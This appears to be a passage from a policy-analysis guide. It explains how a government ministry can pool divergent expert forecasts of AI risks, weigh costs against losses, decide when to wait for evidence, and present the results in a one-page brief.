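An official might prefer to skip the pooling and ask what each source implies for the budget. Without a programme, the expected loss is $0.5 billion if the first source is right, $2 billion if the second is and $6 billion if the third is. The average is $2.83 billion, or 28.3% of L. This is exactly the linear pool, because L is a common factor:

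w₁p₁L + w₂p₂L + w₃p₃L = (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃) × L

Anyone who averages the sources' expected losses is therefore using a linear pool, perhaps without noticing. When the sources are rival theories, this is a good reason to make the linear pool the default for decisions of this kind.

The two methods give different results if the theories disagree about the size of the loss. Suppose the third source expects AI to spread so quickly that the loss would be $20 billion. The average expected loss is then (0.5 + 2 + 12) / 3, or $4.83 billion, whereas multiplying the pooled probability by the original $10 billion gives only $2.83 billion. A $4 billion programme that averts the whole loss would be worthwhile, but the lower figure would lead the analyst to reject it. In such cases the analyst should average the expected losses.

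Forecasts of losses vary with the pace of AI progress. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that LEAP's median expert expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to reach $46 billion in 2031 if AI progresses slowly to 2030, and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly. Reported losses were nearly $21 billion in 2025.

### Choosing without weights

Officials who don't want to defend any set of weights can instead look at how badly each choice could turn out if the true probability is anywhere from 5% to 60%. A choice's expected regret at a given probability is how much more it costs, on average, than the better choice at that probability.

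With C/L = 0.25, the expected regret from acting is highest if the probability is 5%, because the ministry pays 0.25L to avoid an expected loss of 0.05L, a regret of 0.20L. The expected regret from waiting is highest at 60%, where it is 0.60L − 0.25L = 0.35L. To minimize its largest expected regret, the ministry should act.

This rule favours acting whenever C/L is below the midpoint of the range, here 32.5%. It therefore favours acting at C/L = 30%, even though all four pooled figures are below 30%.

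Taking the midpoint avoids weights, but only the lowest and highest forecasts determine the answer, so the source at 20% has no influence. Adding a source that gave 95% would raise the midpoint from 32.5% to 50%, so people would argue about which sources to include instead of how to weight them.

"Regret" also has a simpler meaning that leads to a different rule. Once the ministry knows what happened, its regret is C if it acted and the event didn't occur, and L − C if it waited and the event did occur. Minimising the larger of these means acting whenever C is less than half of L, whatever the forecasts are. An analyst who recommends a programme "to minimise regret" should say which meaning she used.

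| Rule | Act if C/L is below | What the rule assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 28% | The sources are rival theories, equally likely to be right, with the same loss under each |
| Logarithmic pool | 21% | The sources are imperfect readings of much the same evidence |
| Median | 20% | The middle source is a fair guide, and an extreme one may be faulty |
| Logarithmic pool, extremized by 1.5 | 12% | Each source has evidence the others lack, and the base rate is 50% |
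| Smallest largest expected regret | 32.5% | The true probability is between 5% and 60%, and nobody can defend weights |
| Smallest largest expected loss | 60% | The ministry should plan for the highest forecast |

The ministry's sources probably hold rival theories, so the regret calculation is a useful check on the linear pool. When both methods favour the same choice, as they do at C/L = 0.25, an official can act without deciding how to treat the disagreement.

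### Waiting for more evidence

So far, waiting has meant never acting. The ministry could also wait a year and then decide. Suppose, as in the note to the minister, there is a one-in-four chance that next year's evidence will raise the probability to 49% and a three-in-four chance that it will lower it to 21%. For the $2.5 billion programme, the expected costs are:

- **Act now:** $2.5 billion.
- **Never act:** 28% of $10 billion, or $2.8 billion.
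- **Decide in a year:** $2.5 billion if the probability rises and the ministry acts, and an expected loss of $2.1 billion if it falls and the ministry doesn't. Weighted by their chances, these come to $2.2 billion.

Waiting a year is the cheapest option by $0.3 billion, provided the programme works as well when it starts late. This advantage would disappear if the delay meant that the programme averted only three-quarters of the loss, which is a real possibility because retraining takes time.

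New evidence is worth waiting for only if some plausible result would change the decision. For the $1.5 billion programme, the ministry would act at either 21% or 49%, so it gains nothing by waiting.

Forecasters can say in advance how much a result would change their views. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists about a trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. The 153 novices had eight weeks to complete tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. The median forecaster expected 27% of those with AI to complete the three main tasks, compared with 12% of those with only the internet. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

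The forecasters had put the chance of a major human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 at 0.3%. Of the 65 who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%. They also forecast the risk under several possible results of a repeat trial. Their median forecast was 0.7% if 25% of the AI group and 5% of the other group succeeded, and 1.3% if half of the AI group succeeded.

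A health ministry could use these answers directly. If a safeguard is worth its cost when the annual risk is above 0.5%, a success rate of 25% would change the decision. The forecasters expected only 7% in a 2026 repeat, and the middle half of their forecasts ran from 6% to 7.5%. Taken at face value, these forecasts give the ministry little reason to wait for the repeat. But the same forecasters had expected the first trial's AI group to do five times as well as it did, so their range is probably too narrow.

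### Separate forecasts for separate scenarios

When forecasters disagree about the pace of AI progress, an analyst can report a forecast for each pace instead of one total. LEAP did this between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert's chances that AI would cause one were:

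| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After slow AI progress to 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| After rapid AI progress to 2030 | 1% | 5% | 10% |

LEAP also has a moderate scenario. Leaving it out for simplicity, and writing r for the chance of rapid progress, the total risk by 2100 is

total = r × 10% + (1 − r) × 2%

If r is 10%, the total is 2.8%. If r is 50%, it is 6%. Two officials who accept the same expert forecasts and disagree only about the pace of AI can therefore reach totals that differ by about a factor of two, and publishing a single total would hide that disagreement.

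The total depends on the chance given to rapid progress. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, the economists' average was 14.0% and the superforecasters' was 12.6%, which give totals of about 3.1% and 3.0%. But both groups were forecasting a panel's verdict, which raises the same doubt as LEAP's 23%. In *explaining a subtle but important error in the leap survey*, the forum writer titotal gives an example in which someone who thinks rapid progress is 23% likely should put the chance of a "rapid" verdict at 36%. Using 36% instead of 23% would raise the total from 3.8% to 4.9%.

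Separate forecasts also make it possible to plan for each case. Suppose a precaution costs 5% of the loss it would prevent. The table compares three plans by their expected cost, as a share of L:

| Plan | If r = 10% | If r = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Take the precaution now | 5% | 5% |
| Never take it | 2.8% | 6% |
| Take it in 2030 if progress has been rapid | 2.3% | 3.5% |

The third plan has the lowest cost in both columns, so the two officials can agree on it even if they disagree about the pace of AI. This holds for any C/L between 2% and 10%. The plan depends on the precaution still working if it starts in 2030, and on someone recognising rapid progress when it happens. The experts place only one of the ten percentage points of risk before 2030, which suggests there would be time.

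The eight-point gap between the scenarios isn't the benefit a government would get by slowing AI down, a point Karger and colleagues make about their own scenarios. A world with rapid AI progress probably differs from one with slow progress in other ways too, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of faster AI. For example, rapid progress might be more likely where governments are bad at regulating technology, and such governments would also handle a slower technology badly.

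### Forecasting what a policy would do

In 2023, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, ran a two-day workshop to forecast the effects of policies directly. About 20 professional forecasters and specialists started from four scenarios for 2030, ranging from a lasting pause in AI development to human extinction. They listed the developments that would lead to each scenario, then forecast how likely these were with and without particular policies.

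On one question, participants put the chance of AI agents that improve the software around them at 90% without restrictions and 67% if a law stopped language models from sending requests to themselves. Adding a ban on publishing powerful models lowered the forecast to 60%. But they gave the first restriction only a 7% chance of becoming law by 2027, and both restrictions together a 5% chance.

To estimate the value of campaigning for a policy, an official can multiply three numbers: how much the campaign raises the policy's chance of adoption, how much the policy lowers the chance of a harmful event, and the loss from that event. If a campaign raised the first restriction's chance of adoption from 7% to 17%, and the restriction lowered the chance of self-improving agents by 23 percentage points, the campaign would lower that chance by 0.10 × 23, or 2.3 percentage points.

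The organisers warned that the forecasts had "low to moderate resilience", meaning that new information could easily change them. On average, only five or six people answered each question. The group gave a 45% chance that open models would match GPT-4 by 2027, and open models did so well before then. That outcome undermines the forecast for a ban on publishing powerful models, since many are already public.

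Forecasts of this kind have a deeper problem, because governments tend to adopt policies when things are going badly. The participants thought limits on computing power for AI training were three times as likely by 2025 if an AI disaster came first, 30% against 10%. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI turns out to be dangerous, and use the same two adoption rates:

| | Dangerous AI (20%) | Safer AI (80%) |
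|---|---|---|
| Chance the government adopts the policy | 30% | 10% |
| Chance of catastrophe without the policy | 10% | 2% |
| Chance of catastrophe with the policy | 6% | 1% |

The policy lowers the overall risk from 3.6% to 2.0%. But a forecaster asked how likely a catastrophe is with and without the policy would correctly answer 3.1% if the government adopts it and 3.3% if it doesn't. The policy looks almost useless because governments mostly adopt it where the danger is greatest. Karger and colleagues avoided this problem by telling respondents to estimate each policy's effect in isolation and ignore the conditions that might lead to its adoption. Any ministry that commissions such forecasts should do the same.

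Their results also show that the policy with the largest forecast effect isn't always the one forecasters prefer. Economists expected a federal job guarantee to raise labour force participation more than any of the other five policies, yet only 13.7% supported it. They expected a smaller effect from retraining, which 71.8% supported.

Biosecurity has some of the most detailed forecasts of what safeguards would achieve. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts and 22 top forecasters. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. That estimate rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and fell back to 0.4% with safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders.

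To decide what such safeguards are worth, a government also needs L, the loss from an epidemic. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that AI could raise the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%. It puts the expected harm from this increase at 12,000 deaths, or about $100 billion, a year. Dividing the deaths by the 0.85-point increase gives 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, valued at roughly $8 million each. The safeguards in the experts' forecasts also remove 0.85 points, so they would be worth up to $100 billion a year if the epidemics were equally severe. If each epidemic killed only 100,000 people, the safeguards would be worth about $7 billion a year. In this case, the estimate of L affects the result more than any plausible choice of pooling formula.

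Some risk assessments leave out the loss and compare the probability with a fixed limit. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts gave 18 of these risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if nobody adds new safeguards. With pragmatic safeguards, five were still above 10%. The initiative argues that under most risk-management frameworks, a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be "intolerable" and require action.

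That limit makes sense only if the losses are comparable. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026), the study counted more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy as catastrophic. A $100 billion loss is serious, but far less severe than LEAP's catastrophe, which would kill some 800 million people.

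The MIT figures are also hard to reconcile with LEAP's. Eighteen independent risks of 10% each would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe in five years. LEAP's median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050, and a 25% chance that this would happen by 2031 if it happens at all. Together these imply about a 16% chance by 2031. Both panels can be right only if the 18 risks overlap almost completely or consist mainly of harm to democracy and privacy.

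### A one-page brief

The analyst can put everything the minister needs on one page. For the $2.5 billion programme, it might look like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Will AI be able to do most office work as well as a good employee by 2030, if governments don't deliberately slow it down? The programme costs $2.5 billion and would avert about $10 billion, so it is worthwhile above 25%. |
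| Converted forecasts | 5%, 20% and 60%, each with its date, original wording and conversion |
| Pooled figure | 28%, from a linear pool with equal weights, chosen by a named official |
| Spread | 5–60% between sources; 22–37% under other defensible weights |
| Causes of disagreement | Mainly rival theories of whether AI will speed up its own development |
| Result under other choices | Smallest largest expected regret: act. Logarithmic pool (21%), median (20%) and extremized pool (12%): wait. Deciding in a year is cheapest if the delay wastes less than a quarter of the benefit. |
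| Cruxes | If an independent trial by the end of 2027 finds that AI can do a week of ordinary office work unaided, the figure rises to 49%. Otherwise it falls to 21%. |
| Rescoring | 1 June 2027, then every six months, and within two weeks of a crux being settled |

Each part can go wrong once people start using the brief.

An event can fit the purpose of a forecasting question but not its wording. LEAP's median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released them. A ministry waiting for the question to resolve "yes" would have missed a major change in US policy. The brief should list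 a few possible near misses and state in advance how the ministry would treat them.

Keeping the original forecast, the conversion and the result side by side makes it easy to spot when someone updating a source has pasted its new headline figure over the converted one. With LEAP, this mistake would replace the unconditional figure with a conditional date for AGI, and the pooled probability would change for no good reason.

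People who quote the pooled figure tend to leave out the formula and weights behind it. Suppose the middle source's forecast rises from 20% to 30% and a new analyst switches to the logarithmic pool in the same month. The published figure falls from 28% to 24%, even though the only forecast that changed went up. The analyst should record separately how much of each change comes from new forecasts, new weights and a new formula.

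Readers easily confuse the range of the sources' forecasts with the range of combined forecasts under different weights, and this can reverse a decision. If the programme cost $3 billion, the regret rule would favour acting with the sources' range of 5–60%, whose midpoint is 32.5%. It would favour waiting with the range under different weights, 22–37%, whose midpoint is 29.5%. Only the wider range describes how far the sources disagree about the event.

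An analyst's explanation of why forecasts disagree can be wrong and is rarely tested. Parry and colleagues found that forecasts of outbreak risk became much closer after the trial, which suggests that missing evidence caused part of the earlier disagreement. But the forecasters saw one another's forecasts at the same time as the results, so some may simply have moved towards the group. If the ministry wants to know why its sources disagree, it should share the evidence first and the forecasts later.

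**Result under other choices.** A long list of alternatives lets readers pick the row that supports what they already wanted. Setting C/L before calculating any pooled figure limits this selective reading. The brief can then leave out any alternative that leads to the same decision as the main choice, unless it's needed as a check.

The list of cruxes should be short and limited to questions whose answers would change the combined forecast. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues drew 75 questions from interviews with 21 AI experts and three superforecasters, then ranked the questions by how much the answers would tell people about the risk of extinction by 2100. A ministry can track the top three or four of these, but not all 75.

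Cruxes can also be settled years before most forecasters expect. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that most participants didn't expect AI to match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. The median expert had said that this would raise the annual risk of an epidemic from 0.3% to 1.5%, so the 0.3% forecast no longer applied.

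Even so, the ministry shouldn't switch to the conditional figure automatically. When Parry and colleagues surveyed forecasters later in 2025, after o3's result, the median for a similar event was again 0.3%. These were mostly different people, who may have had different views. Or people may overstate how much a future result will move them. Once a crux is settled, the ministry should ask its sources again and use the pre-written figure as a provisional estimate until they answer.

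Without a fixed date for rescoring, officials tend to revise a forecast only when events embarrass them. Averages can also make revision seem less urgent than it is. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from nine months earlier about how important AI will be by 2040, on a ten-level scale where electricity is level 8. The experts' mean rose only from 7.86 to 8.06. But of everyone who answered both times, 15% raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered it by as much.

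Nine months is too long to wait before revising a forecast of what AI will be able to do. LEAP's forecast for the length of tasks that AI would handle by the end of 2026 was nearly out of date before the survey closed, so the brief needs both scheduled revision dates and a rule for revising early. At each scheduled date, the analyst should score only the forecasts whose target dates have passed and replace any source that has stopped updating its forecasts.
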